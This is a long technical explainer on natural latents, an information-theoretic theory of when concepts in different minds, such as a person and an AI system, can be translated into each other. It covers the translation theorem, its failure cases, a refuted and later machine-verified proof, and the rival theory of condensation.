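*Mediation* is the role that the coin's identity played for the two flips. The parts are independent given the latent:

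P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).

*Redundancy* is the condition that either part alone determines the latent. For some functions f₁ and f₂,

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1.

A latent fails redundancy if it includes something private to one part, and fails mediation if it leaves out something the parts share. Alice's whole picture mediates between the two pictures but isn't redundant, because nobody can work out her purple lines from Bob's picture. The number of green lines is redundant but doesn't mediate, because it leaves out where the lines are. The green lines satisfy both conditions, so they are a natural latent.

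The equation f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) is a deterministic constraint of the kind in the Telephone Theorem. An exact natural latent therefore exists if and only if some constraint of this kind holds and the two parts are independent given the shared value of f₁ and f₂.

Few real systems meet either condition exactly, so the theory measures how far a latent falls short. The mediation error is the KL divergence between the true distribution and one in which the latent explains the whole connection between the parts:

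D( P(X₁, X₂, Λ) ‖ P(Λ) P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ) ) ≤ m.

For two parts this divergence equals I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), the information that each part still gives about the other when the observer already knows the latent. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about the latent that remains after an observer examines one part:

H(Λ | X₁) ≤ r and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ r.

Both errors are measured in bits. In the box of gas, X₁ and X₂ could be the detailed states of two well-separated regions at the same moment, each containing a huge number of molecules. An observer can estimate the temperature very precisely from either region, so r is small once the temperature is rounded to a sensible precision. Chaos makes the remaining details of the two regions almost independent, so m is small too.

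### A mediator determines every redundant latent

The central theorem is that if one latent Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and another latent Λ′ over the same parts is redundant, then Λ′ is a function of Λ.

The exact proof takes only a few lines. Fix any value λ of the mediator. Given λ, the parts are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are also independent, since each depends on only one part. But both are equal to Λ′, which means that Λ′ is independent of itself. For any possible value v,

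P(Λ′ = v | λ) = P(f₁(X₁) = v | λ) × P(f₂(X₂) = v | λ) = P(Λ′ = v | λ)².

The only numbers equal to their own squares are 0 and 1. So for each λ, one value of Λ′ has probability 1 and all others have probability 0, which means that Λ determines Λ′.

The mediator is like the only pipe between the two parts, so any information that both parts contain must have passed through it. In the gas, whether the temperature is above 50°C is redundant, since either region reveals it. Pressure and temperature together mediate between the regions, and they determine whether the temperature is above 50°C. So does any other mediator, such as the complete state of all the gas in between, or the pressure and temperature combined with the result of an unrelated die roll.

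When the conditions hold only approximately, the mediator leaves a limited amount of uncertainty about the redundant latent:

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ m + 2r,

where m is the mediation error of Λ and r is the redundancy error of Λ′. Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams, attaching a copy of Λ′ to each part and adding up the errors. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* replaces the diagrams with a short calculation. A calculation of this sort starts by splitting the uncertainty into what X₁ can resolve and what it can't:

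H(Λ′ | Λ) = I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | Λ, X₁).

The last term is at most r, because X₁ alone leaves no more than r bits of uncertainty about Λ′. The other term obeys

I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) ≤ I(X₂; X₁ | Λ) + I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ, X₂) ≤ m + r,

because X₂ and X₁ share at most m bits given Λ, and someone who has seen X₂ has at most r bits left to learn about Λ′. Adding the two limits gives m + 2r.

This is a large improvement on the earlier theorems because the bound applies to finite systems and doesn't grow with the number of molecules or pixels in each part.

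### A worked example with 2,000 coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the bound with a coin whose bias is unknown and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it in two batches of 1,000, which are the parts X₁ and X₂, and notes the median result of each batch (in effect, whether heads or tails came up more often). The mediator Λ is the bias, and the redundant latent Λ′ is the median of the first batch.

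The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. The first batch determines its own median, but the second gives only a prediction of it. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that someone who has seen only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median. A rough check gives the same answer. With 1,000 flips, an observer can estimate the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is seriously uncertain only if the bias is within 0.03 of one half. This has a probability of about 6%, and the uncertainty in those cases is close to one bit.

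The theorem then gives

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits.

The median contains one bit in total, so the bias determines nearly all of it. The bound is loose here because it counts the redundancy error twice, although the error for the first batch is zero. Counting each batch's error separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits, and calculating the uncertainty directly gives about 0.04 bits.

The median is a redundant latent but not a natural one. The two batches share just under 4 bits of information, because the proportion of heads in one is a good guide to the proportion in the other. Given only that most flips in the first batch were heads, the batches still share about 2.9 bits.

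### Smallest, largest and unique

Natural latents have three useful properties that follow directly from the theorem. Suppose Λ is natural.

Because Λ is redundant, every mediator determines it. Anything else that explains the connection between the parts must therefore contain at least as much information as Λ, which makes Λ the smallest mediator. For example, Carol could remember Alice's whole picture, or the green lines and the date, but any memory that serves her purpose has to include the green lines.

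Because Λ is also a mediator, it determines every redundant latent. It is therefore the largest redundant latent and contains everything an observer could learn equally well from either part.

If two latents are both natural, each determines the other, so they can differ only in how they label the same information. For example, an engineer might describe a gas in a piston by temperature and pressure, by temperature and density (the number of molecules per unit of volume), or by pressure and density. The ideal gas law gives the third quantity from any two, so all three descriptions are the same natural latent. If the latents are only approximately natural, each leaves at most m + 2r bits of uncertainty about the other.

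If a natural latent exists over two parts of the world, it is essentially unique, and the world determines what it is. This uniqueness is the closest the program has come to a mathematical statement of its original hypothesis.

### The translation theorem

The main result of the 2025 paper applies these properties to two minds. Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of X₁ and X₂, with latents Λᴬ and Λᴮ respectively. Their models make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each latent accounts for the whole connection between the two variables, but the latents may otherwise differ in any way. The theorem shows that Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever latent he has, if and only if hers is natural.

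If her latent is natural, the guarantee follows, because a natural latent is a function of every mediator and Bob's latent is a mediator.

To prove the converse, suppose that Alice's latent mediates and is a function of every latent Bob might have. Bob could use the raw data X₁ as his latent. Anyone who knows X₁ can learn nothing more about it from X₂, so X₁ trivially mediates between the parts. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ and, by the same reasoning, of X₂. This is the redundancy condition, so her latent is natural. The assumption that Alice's latent mediates is needed because she could otherwise choose a constant, such as the number 7, which explains nothing but is a function of anything Bob might use.

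An earlier version of this argument appeared in *Minimal motivation of natural latents* (October 2024), which describes two agents who study the same spreadsheet. Because the latents in that version could include random noise, the argument had to assume that the agents' latents were related only through the data, and it could guarantee only that Alice's latent was a function of Bob's plus independent noise. *Approximately deterministic natural latents* (July 2024) had already shown that the mathematics becomes shorter and the bounds tighter if either part of the data must nearly determine the latent. The 2025 paper adopts this stricter definition, which also removes the need for the extra assumption, because a latent that Alice can compute from X₁ has no noise of its own that could be related to Bob's latent.

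For alignment, Alice could be a person and Bob an AI system. The guarantee requires the person's concept to be natural, but the AI's latents only have to account for the connection between the two parts. They need not be redundant, small or similar to any human concept. When both conditions hold, the values of the AI's latents determine the value of the person's concept, so a translation exists.

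The trick in the proof also shows that a translation can be uninformative. Suppose the machine is the gas lookup table from Wentworth's published dialogue. Its latent is effectively the raw data X₁, and the function that translates it into Alice's concept is f₁, which Alice already uses to calculate the temperature from the data. The theorem holds, but she learns nothing about the machine. The theorem also holds for a machine that stores every concept in scrambled form, because it sets no limit on how long the translation takes to compute. Wentworth and Lorell claim only translatability "in principle", and they note that two agents who want to communicate must still work out which words refer to which latents.

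### When there is no natural latent

Everything so far depends on a natural latent existing, but often there isn't one. For example, two fair bits that agree 90% of the time have no natural latent, even though they share 0.531 bits of information. The table gives the errors for three candidate latents.

| Latent | Mediation error | Uncertainty after seeing the first bit | Uncertainty after seeing the second bit |
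|---|---|---|---|
| The first bit | 0 | 0 | 0.469 bits |
| A constant | 0.531 bits | 0 | 0 |
| A hidden bit that both copy imperfectly | 0 | 0.298 bits | 0.298 bits |

The first bit mediates exactly, but seeing only the second bit leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the first. A constant is perfectly redundant but leaves all 0.531 bits of the connection unexplained. The hidden bit, a fair bit that each visible bit copies with a 5.3% chance of error, is a compromise. It explains the connection completely, but neither visible bit reveals it reliably. All of these errors are large compared with the 0.531 bits to be explained.

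Translation fails in this example. If Alice uses the first bit as her latent and Bob uses the second, they make identical predictions and both latents mediate, but Bob's latent leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

*Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"*, from June 2026, uses two measures from information theory to explain why such failures are normal. In 1973 Gács and Körner measured how much information two people can extract from correlated observations if they must both write down the same answer without communicating. In 1975 Wyner measured how much information the simplest complete explanation of a correlation must contain. For the two bits, the first measure is 0, the shared information is 0.531 bits, and the second measure is 0.873 bits. An exact natural latent exists only when all three quantities are equal.

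A little noise can make the mutual information between two bits much larger than the amount both people can extract with certainty. If one bit is a perfect copy of the other, both people can extract the full bit. If a random bit replaces the copy 1% of the time, the two bits still share 0.955 bits of information, but the amount both people can extract with certainty drops from 1 bit to 0. Redundancy requires f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for every combination that can occur. The noise makes all four combinations of the two bits possible, so only constant functions meet this requirement.

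So natural latents in a noisy world are nearly always approximate, and the question is how good the approximation can be. A sequel from July 2026, *Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, answers it for pairs of quantities that follow bell curves. Its example is two people who watch the same room through cameras in opposite corners. The analysis rests on an identity that holds for any latent and any two views:

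I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) + I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) = I(Λ; X₁, X₂) − I(X₁; X₂) + I(X₁; X₂ | Λ).

The left-hand side adds up the information each view gives about the latent once the other view is known. The right-hand side is the latent's information about the two views together, minus the information the views share, plus the mediation error. The terms on the left are never larger than the redundancy errors in the 2025 paper, so any lower bound on them also applies to those errors.

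When two views are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, they share 1.2 bits, and no latent can bring both kinds of error below about 0.18 bits. This minimum rises to about a fifth of a bit as the views become more alike, and falls to zero only when they are identical. A latent that fully explains the connection between the views has a larger error, approaching half a bit for each view. But the shared information grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1. At a correlation of 0.999, the views share about 4.5 bits, so a minimum error of a fifth of a bit is small by comparison. Only closely related views can therefore have a good approximate natural latent.

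The bias of a coin or die shows the same behaviour, although Wentworth and Lorell use it as an intuitive example of a natural latent. Suppose Alice and Bob each flip the same coin the same number of times. Seeing Bob's flips doubles Alice's sample and halves the variance of her estimate, which gives her half a bit more information about the bias, however long the runs are. With 1,000 flips each, half a bit is about an eighth of the information the runs share. For that fraction to fall to a twentieth, they would each need about five million flips. Rounding the bias makes it easier to recover from one run, but it also loses some of the information the runs share, so the mediation error grows.

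### Unequal predictions

The translation theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions about the two parts. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a June 2024 post from the program, gives an example in which a small disagreement causes a large error in translation.

It concerns a communication channel that carries a message of a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, while Bob is almost certain that the channel is broken and the output is random noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵. The KL divergence between their predictions is about 50 bits, which is small compared with the million bits in the message.

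For Alice, the message is a natural latent between input and output, with an error of about a billionth of a bit. For Bob, the input and output have almost nothing in common, so an empty latent is natural, with about the same error. The two latents differ by a million bits even though both errors are tiny. With larger messages and smaller probabilities, this difference can grow exponentially relative to the divergence.

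A reader of the post doubted that this was a fault, since a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can and should change how neuroscientists divide up the brain. Alice and Bob believe they live in very different worlds, so their concepts differ too. *Minimal motivation of natural latents* adds that agents who disagree like this could settle the matter by experiment. Here, comparing one message at both ends of the channel would be enough. These replies are convincing when the agents can run the test, but they help less with situations neither agent has met, where a disagreement could go unnoticed until it mattered.

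A July 2024 post gives a partial repair. It constructs a latent for each agent by resampling each part given the others, and bounds how much the two latents can differ in what they imply about the data. The bound grows with the number of parts, and the post calls the result mediocre. The 2025 theorem still requires the agents to make equal predictions, though a later version of the theory, based on the lengths of computer programs, avoids some of the difficulty.

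Alice and Bob have to agree only about the two parts in question and may disagree about everything else. A machine could predict the weather far better than any person and still make the same predictions as people about whether a chair will hold together when someone moves it, so the theorem could apply to chairs. A version that tolerated small disagreements would cover far more cases, since a more capable predictor will usually be at least slightly better at predicting even familiar things.

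### An agreed division into parts

Alice and Bob must also divide the world into the same X₁ and X₂, because whether a natural latent exists can depend on the division. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* shows this with a coin of unknown bias. If the parts are three individual flips, there is no natural latent. Any candidate would have to be recoverable from a single flip, so it would contain at most one bit and essentially be that flip. But a flip can't be recovered from the other two, and knowing it doesn't make them independent. If the parts are instead two batches of 500 flips, the bias is an approximate natural latent, subject to the half-bit error.

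The same step is necessary for everyday concepts. The general properties of dogs can't be a natural latent over individual dogs, because a particular dog may have three legs. They can be one over large random groups of dogs, since any group of a thousand or more gives nearly the same statistics. This seems circular, because someone has to know which animals are dogs before grouping them. The post compares the problem to clustering, in which a program alternates between assigning items to groups and estimating each group's typical properties until neither changes. The procedure can have more than one stable result, but usually only a few. A reader objected that this moves the problem from the choice of objects to the choice of properties, since a person who decides to compare fur, barks and genomes already knows a good deal about dogs. The reply was that many different sets of properties should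 produce the same clusters. That is plausible for dogs, but it is an empirical claim that the theorem doesn't support.

Another reader pointed out that the atoms in a single dog pose a harder problem. It's impossible to tell from a single atom whether it belongs to a dog or a cat, so "this is a dog" isn't redundant over atoms. Using larger pieces of tissue usually solves this, but not always. In a precisely engineered nanomachine, the position of one arm might be compatible with several quite different states of the whole. The program has also used a weaker redundancy condition, which requires only that the latent be recoverable when any one part is missing. That seems too weak, since a person can recognise a dog with far more than one atom missing. Wentworth and Lorell replied that they were still working on a suitable condition in between.

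In the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet, tiny magnets on a grid tend to point the same way as their neighbours. There is no natural latent over individual magnets, because neighbours affect each other directly. But if the tendency is strong enough, most of the grid settles into one direction, which an observer can determine from any large piece of it. That direction is a natural latent over widely separated pieces, and many ways of choosing the pieces give nearly the same result. If most useful divisions of the world behave like this, Alice and Bob don't need to agree on exactly the same one. The program's researchers expect this to be typical but have no general theorem showing that it is, and Chan, Lang and Jenner's objection about the choice of variables remains open.

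### Latents that explain everything

The remaining assumption is that Bob's latents fully account for the connection between the two parts, meaning that the parts are independent given the latents. This has to hold only in Bob's model. If it does, and his predictions match Alice's, the theorem applies whether or not the latents correspond to anything real.

A mind with limited time and memory will probably leave some connections unexplained. Any information the parts still share in Bob's model counts as mediation error and weakens the guarantee by the same amount. For example, someone who thinks of a wooden chair as a rigid object can predict a leg's position from the seat's, but treats the small vibrations in each piece as unrelated. That description works well for moving furniture, but it leaves out much of what connects the pieces acoustically, since a tap on the seat sends sound through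 the whole chair. The error therefore depends on how much detail X₁ and X₂ contain.

The assumption is also hard to check in a trained network, because a researcher would have to identify which internal quantities count as latents and what probability distribution over the data they imply. Counting the entire internal state as the latents makes mediation easier to satisfy but weakens the guarantee, because the translation may then need all of that state as its input.

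### From translation to convergence

The theorem shows that a natural concept can be translated into the terms of any model that meets the conditions. It doesn't show that a mind will learn the concept or store it as a separate quantity. For example, Bob's latent might be the raw data, which is enough to work out the concept even if Bob never does. The 2021 plan called for theorems about which systems learn which abstractions in which environments, and this result doesn't provide them.

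Wentworth and Lorell say the mathematics suggests convergence. A system that predicts one part of the world from another, but can carry only limited information from the observed part to the prediction, has a reason to use the smallest mediator. A system that must reach the same conclusion when individual inputs are missing or unreliable has a reason to track redundant information. When a natural latent exists, it serves both purposes.

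The argument from limited memory works well for Carol and the green lines, but *Natural Latents: The Concepts* says that it fails for dogs. The general properties of dogs include a typical genome, which takes up about 1.2 gigabytes and which nobody could discover by looking at dogs. People evidently don't carry this summary in their heads, so limited memory can't explain why they have the concept. They seem to organise their thinking around a latent whose value they mostly don't know, and the post describes why they do this as an open research question. Its other argument is that two people who learn the word "dog" from different dogs still understand each other, which would be difficult unless the word referred to something they could learn from either set of dogs. This is good evidence for redundancy in human concepts, but much weaker evidence for mediation.

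There are also far more natural latents than concepts. The green lines in the art project are a perfect natural latent, but only Carol has a reason to think about them. One particular cat's genome is an approximate natural latent over that cat's cells, and hardly anyone needs to know it. The program has suggested in response that latents shared across larger regions of the world are more likely to be useful, so the features common to all cats matter to more minds than one cat's genome. That is a sensible rule of thumb, but it depends on what a mind needs to do, which is not part of the two conditions. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (May 2024) accepts that the concepts inside a neural network could in principle be "totally different" from human ones, with no faithful mapping between them. It doesn't expect this, but its reason is experimental evidence about what networks contain.

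## Extensions, a corrected proof and the rival theory of condensation

The translation theorem applies only to minds that make exactly the same predictions, and a tiny disagreement can ruin the translation. In July 2024 the program published *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*, which gives a version of the theorem that avoids this problem by replacing probabilities with the lengths of computer programs. The paper uses this version to explain how two minds could agree on what a word means after seeing a single example.

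### Concepts as parts of a shortest program

A Solomonoff inductor is an idealised predictor that considers every program that could have produced its data and gives shorter programs more weight. Nobody can build one, because no general procedure can determine which programs ever finish. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. It replaces entropy, and K(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that computes y from x.

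Suppose the data are strings x₁, …, xₙ, such as digital records of n glasses of the same drink. A string Λ mediates if Λ, stored once, plus one extra string per record describes the whole collection in only a few bits more than the shortest possible description. A string Λ′ is redundant if, for each record, Λ′ plus an extra string describes that record in only a few bits more than its shortest description. As in the probabilistic version, any mediator nearly determines any redundant string, that is, K(Λ′ | Λ) ≈ 0.

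For example, suppose eight records each contain the same 10,000-bit recipe and 500 bits of their own random detail. Storing the recipe once and the details of all eight takes 14,000 bits, which is the minimum, and the recipe is a natural latent. The recipe combined with the first record's details also mediates, but it isn't redundant, because describing it together with the second record takes 11,000 bits, while the second record alone takes 10,500. Half the recipe is redundant but doesn't mediate, because the other half must then be stored eight times, which brings the total to 49,000 bits.

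Two inductors that see the same strings and use the same programming language have no probabilities to disagree about. But the error terms grow with the logarithm of the data's complexity and include unspecified constants, so the theorem is informative only about concepts much longer than those terms. The translation is also short but not necessarily fast. A typical step in such proofs finds the shortest program for a string by running every program of the right length until one outputs the string. For 100-bit programs, that means running about 10³⁰ of them for a time that nobody can calculate in advance.

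In the story that gives the post its title, a customer in a foreign bar points at someone else's unfamiliar drink and asks for one. The bartender points at a picture to check, the customer agrees, and the expected drink arrives. If the customer sorted drinks by colour and the bartender by alcohol content, the customer could want a blue drink and get a pink one of the same strength. One gesture can't rule out all such mismatches, just as a baby can't work out from one labelled apple which of all possible categories "apple" refers to.

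In the proposed solution, both inductors try to divide the drinks into groups so that each group has its own natural latent and drinks in different groups share no information. If such a division exists, it is unique, since any two drinks that share information must go in the same group and any two that don't must go in different ones. Each group's latent is also unique, up to a short translation. Pointing therefore only has to pick out one of a few groups, and a word can do the same once both speakers associate it with a group. When the bartender makes a new glass from the same recipe with new random details, the customer's version of the recipe describes the new glass as well as it described the earlier ones.

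Taken literally, the requirement that groups share no information would put all the drinks in a bar in one group, because they are all liquids in containers. To avoid this, the post measures complexity relative to background knowledge that both inductors have. The inductors then have to agree on which knowledge to use. The post's best guess is that natural latents organise that knowledge too, but this assumes the same kind of agreement about the background knowledge. The post also assumes that the inductors already agree on what counts as an individual drink, and calls this its most egregious simplification. It mentions that real categories may form hierarchies, as when two beers share something that wine lacks, but its method of grouping doesn't cover them.

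### Does a noisy natural latent imply a deterministic one?

The program's original definition of a natural latent had a weaker redundancy condition than the one in the 2025 paper. It required only that, once an observer has seen one part, the other part gives almost no further information about the latent:

I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) ≈ 0 and I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) ≈ 0.

Latents that satisfy this condition and mediation are called stochastic, because they may contain noise of their own. An example is the green lines in Alice's picture combined with an unrelated die roll. Neither picture reveals the roll, but once one picture is known, the other adds no information about it. Latents that meet the stricter condition are called deterministic, and this example is not one of them because it includes the die roll.

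When the conditions hold exactly, the possible combinations of X₁ and X₂ fall into separate blocks, and within each block X₁ and X₂ are independent. The label of the block is a deterministic natural latent, so whenever a stochastic one exists, a deterministic one does too. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to know whether this is still approximately true when the conditions hold only approximately.

A positive answer would let researchers test for the weaker condition and still use the stronger guarantees. Stochastic latents are relatively easy to look for in data because they are sets of three variables in which each mediates between the other two. Wentworth and Lorell had based an earlier conference paper on them to keep the results general enough for real systems. They later called the paper mediocre, mainly because every guarantee came with a confusing caveat.

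On 21 April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof. Four months later they published their own in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* and closed the bounty. They wrote that they expected nearly all their later work on natural latents to build on the result. They then rewrote the conference paper around deterministic latents.

### The error

The proof relied on a result from *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, published separately that August. Resampling discards a stochastic latent's value and draws a new one using only X₂. The new latent depends only on X₂ and fresh noise, so X₁ gives no further information about it once X₂ is known, and one of the two redundancy conditions holds exactly. The theorem stated that the error on the other condition would be at most nine times the larger of the two original errors.

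To prove this, they first showed that all the errors could be shrunk together. Replacing the latent with a blank 999 times out of 1,000 divides every error by 1,000, so a counterexample with large errors would imply one with tiny errors. It therefore seemed enough to consider tiny errors. For these, they replaced KL divergence with a squared distance between the square roots of the probabilities, then used ordinary geometry to get the factor of nine.

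In October 2025, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found that this approximation was invalid. It works only if the ratio between each outcome's probabilities under the two distributions is close to 1, and adding blanks doesn't change that ratio. If an outcome has a probability of 1% under one distribution and 0.001% under the other, the blanks reduce these to 0.001% and 0.000001%, and the first is still 1,000 times the second. For a rare outcome with that ratio, the approximation gives less than a third of the true divergence, however small the probabilities become.

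Gillen and Harwood also had a counterexample to the theorem itself, in which the error grew by a factor of more than 10. They soon found others in which the factor has no upper limit. To see how this can happen, suppose two gauges each read "on" or "off". They both read "on" half the time and almost always agree, but once in a million readings the first is off while the second is on. The latent is a flag that goes up one time in a thousand when the first gauge is on, and never when that gauge is off.

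This flag is almost perfectly redundant in the stochastic sense. The second gauge adds nothing to the first, and the first adds only about 1.4 billionths of a bit to the second. Resampling makes the flag depend on the second gauge instead. If the first gauge is off and the second is on, the flag now has a one in a thousand chance of going up, but someone who sees only the first gauge would put that chance at one in 500 million. KL divergence penalises such a mismatch heavily, and the error rises to about 19 billionths of a bit, 13 times the original. If the gauges disagreed only once in a trillion readings, the factor would be about 27. (The theorem formally requires every combination to be possible, but giving the missing ones a negligible probability changes nothing.)

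Both pairs of researchers had seen such cases in numerical tests and mistaken them for rounding errors. Gillen spent a full day looking for a bug in his code before he began to doubt the theorem. After checking the counterexample, Wentworth and Lorell thought it more than 80% likely that this was "a fundamental and fatal flaw for a pretty big chunk of our theory".

The damage was more limited, because the translation theorem in the 2025 paper assumes a deterministic latent from the start and its proof doesn't use resampling. But the program had lost its reason for believing that the weaker, more easily tested condition was enough. The only reason to doubt that it was enough was the lack of a proof. Gillen had spent a week looking for a distribution without a good deterministic latent and had found none. In every case he tried, the best deterministic error was within a factor of two of the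 best stochastic one.

### The repairs

On 31 October 2025 Lorell showed that resampling works if Jensen–Shannon divergence is the measure of error. This compares two distributions U and V with their average M:

JS(U, V) = ½ D(U‖M) + ½ D(V‖M).

The average gives every outcome at least half the probability that either distribution gives it, so a rare mismatch cannot produce an enormous penalty. The square root of this divergence also behaves like a distance, which KL divergence does not, so the geometric argument becomes valid. If the original errors are ε₁ and ε₂ for redundancy and ε₃ for mediation, resampling reduces one redundancy error to zero and leaves the others at no more than 5(ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃). In the gauge example, resampling roughly doubles the redundancy error, no matter how rarely the gauges disagree.

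This fixed the resampling step but not the proof that depended on it, because a resampled latent can still contain noise. The program's other theorems also use KL divergence and entropy, and Lorell wasn't sure whether to convert them all to the new measure.

Meanwhile, Gillen and Harwood kept working on the original question. Harwood showed that any latent computed from both parts has redundancy errors of at most H(X₂ | X₁) and H(X₁ | X₂), so the question is easy when the parts nearly determine each other. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* bounds the errors of several simple kinds of deterministic latent, starting with constant ones.

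Lorell settled the question on 11 August 2026, after about a month of work with large language models. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It shows that for any two variables with finitely many values, there is a function Γ of the data such that, for every latent Λ,

I(X₁; X₂ | Γ) + H(Γ | X₁) + H(Γ | X₂) ≤ C × [I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) + I(Λ; X₁ | X₂)],

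where C is the same number for all distributions. The left-hand side is the total error of the deterministic latent, and the square brackets contain the total error of the stochastic one. An approximate stochastic latent therefore always implies an approximate deterministic one, as Wentworth and Lorell had conjectured.

Lorell's value for C was 1,771. Anthropic's Claude Fable found a proof that lowered it to 698, and a later proof lowered it to 96. The true value is at least 1.948, and Lorell expects it to be between 2 and 5. Another machine-checked proof, found mainly by GPT-5.6, covers any number of variables, with a bound that depends on that number.

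The theorem's usefulness depends on the size of C, because a constant latent already has a total error equal to the information the two parts share. With C at 96, the theorem guarantees an improvement on a constant only if the stochastic errors add up to less than 1/96 of that information. For example, two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin with unknown bias share just under 4 bits, and the errors of the bias as a stochastic latent add up to about 1 bit. The theorem then guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most about 96 bits, which is no help when a constant's error is under 4 bits. If C were 2, the bound would be about 2 bits, roughly half the constant's error.

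It also matters that the theorem adds the errors together, because a stricter version, in which the deterministic latent must have at least as small a mediation error as the stochastic one, is false. The two fair bits that agree 90% of the time provide a counterexample. A stochastic latent that reveals the first bit 1% of the time and is otherwise blank has a redundancy error of about 0.005 bits and explains 1% of the connection between the bits. A constant latent explains none of the connection, so its mediation error is larger. Any other deterministic latent has a redundancy error of at least 0.469 bits, about 100 times that of the stochastic latent.

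Lorell chose not to write the proof out in prose, calling it unfit "for even impolite human company". The conjecture is proved, but the researchers who posed it still don't know why it is true. The invalid proof of 2025 had seemed to explain it by showing how to merge the values of a noisy latent into a deterministic one. Lorell next wants to find a smaller constant and a proof that people can follow, preferably one that shows how to construct Γ.

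### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's 2025 paper *Condensation: a theory of concepts* addresses the same problem as natural latents but deals with many concepts at once, including hierarchies. Abram Demski's *Condensation* (2025), the main introduction to the theory, contrasts it with compression. A compressed file is as short as possible, but a reader usually has to unpack all of it to find one fact. Condensation organises information so that a reader can answer a question without retrieving much that is irrelevant.

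Demski illustrates the theory with an information desk that has a shelf of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. Visitors may ask several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The less text the clerk has to fetch in total, the better the arrangement. A notebook on differential equations would be tagged for both fluid mechanics and population dynamics. If each subject had its own copy of the material, the clerk would fetch it twice for anyone who asked about both.

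In the mathematical version, the questions are variables X₁, …, Xₙ and the notebooks are latent variables. Y_A is the latent tagged with the set of questions A, and all the latents tagged with a question must together determine its answer. The score for a set of questions S is the total entropy of the latents the clerk has to fetch:

score(S) = Σ H(Y_A | all latents whose tags include A and more),

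where the sum covers every A that overlaps S. The entropies are conditional because the clerk always has the more general notebooks at hand when reading a specific one. No score can be lower than the entropy of the answers, H(X_S), and a condensation is perfect if its score equals that minimum for every possible S.

Suppose four towns each report three yes-or-no facts: the season, the weather and a piece of local news. The season, summer or winter, is the same everywhere. The weather, wet or dry, is the same for towns 1 and 2 in the north and the same for towns 3 and 4 in the south. Each town has its own news. These seven facts are independent, and each is equally likely to go either way. A perfect condensation puts the season in a notebook with all four tags, each region's weather in a notebook with two tags, and each town's news in a notebook of its own. The table gives the number of bits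 the clerk has to fetch.

| Arrangement | Town 1 | Towns 1 and 2 | Towns 1 and 3 | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One full notebook per town | 3 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| A single notebook for everything | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Season, weather and news separately | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Minimum possible | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 |

There is no natural latent over these four reports. The season is the only fact that every report reveals, but towns in the same region still share their weather once the season is known. The season and both regions' weather together would explain everything the reports share, but nobody can learn the southern weather from a northern report. Natural latents do exist over well-chosen groups. The season and their region's weather together form a natural latent over towns 1 and 2, and the season alone is a natural latent between the north and the south. So the theory of natural latents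 can find the same structure if someone first chooses the right groups, whereas a condensation contains all of it.

Eisenstat's main theorem shows that any two perfect condensations of the same variables correspond. For any set of tags, the latents with those tags or broader ones in one condensation determine the equivalent latents in the other. The broader latents are needed because individual notebooks can differ. For example, a second clerk might record the northern weather as "typical" for a dry summer or a wet winter and "untypical" otherwise. That notebook alone gives no information about whether the north is wet or dry, but a reader who also has the season notebook can work it out. If the scores are only close to perfect, some information may end up in neighbouring notebooks, but the theorem still guarantees an approximate match when a somewhat larger set of notebooks is included.

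The two theories have the same core. In a perfect condensation, any single variable in a latent's tags is enough to recover the latent, and the latents account for all the connections between variables, so redundancy and mediation hold at every level of the hierarchy. Giving an approximate natural latent all the tags, and storing each variable separately to supply the remaining details, produces a condensation with at most twice the error. Conversely, a condensation provides a natural latent over any set of variables with no finer shared structure.

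However, condensation makes stronger assumptions about the minds it compares. Eisenstat's theorem requires both minds to organise their information well, whereas the translation theorem requires only one of them to have a natural latent. For alignment, this means that an AI whose internal variables formed a poor condensation would fall outside Eisenstat's theorem, even if a person's concepts were perfectly organised. Condensation also requires the latents to reproduce every variable exactly, including private details such as each town's local news, which a natural latent leaves out.

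The assumptions about retrieval have no counterpart in the theory of natural latents. Questions must arrive in sets, and the clerk must fetch every notebook with a matching tag. Demski finds these rules hard to justify except by the results they make possible. If the clerk could choose notebooks more freely, the best arrangement would be a separate compressed answer for every question, with no shared concepts. Demski suggests that penalizing storage as well as retrieval might bring shared concepts back, but this is not yet a worked-out theory.

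A good condensation does not always exist, either. Suppose that two bits are independent and a third records whether they differ. Any two of the three are independent, so no latent can be recovered from each of two different bits, and the clerk has to store each bit separately. Fetching all three then takes 3 bits, although the minimum is 2 because any two determine the third. Natural latents also fail in this case.

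Demski reports that Eisenstat thinks Wentworth's theory relies too much on there being a single correct way to describe the world, and that he prefers to speak of what different minds have in common. The mathematics of condensation doesn't reflect this difference, because it also specifies conditions under which one set of latents is correct, up to translation.

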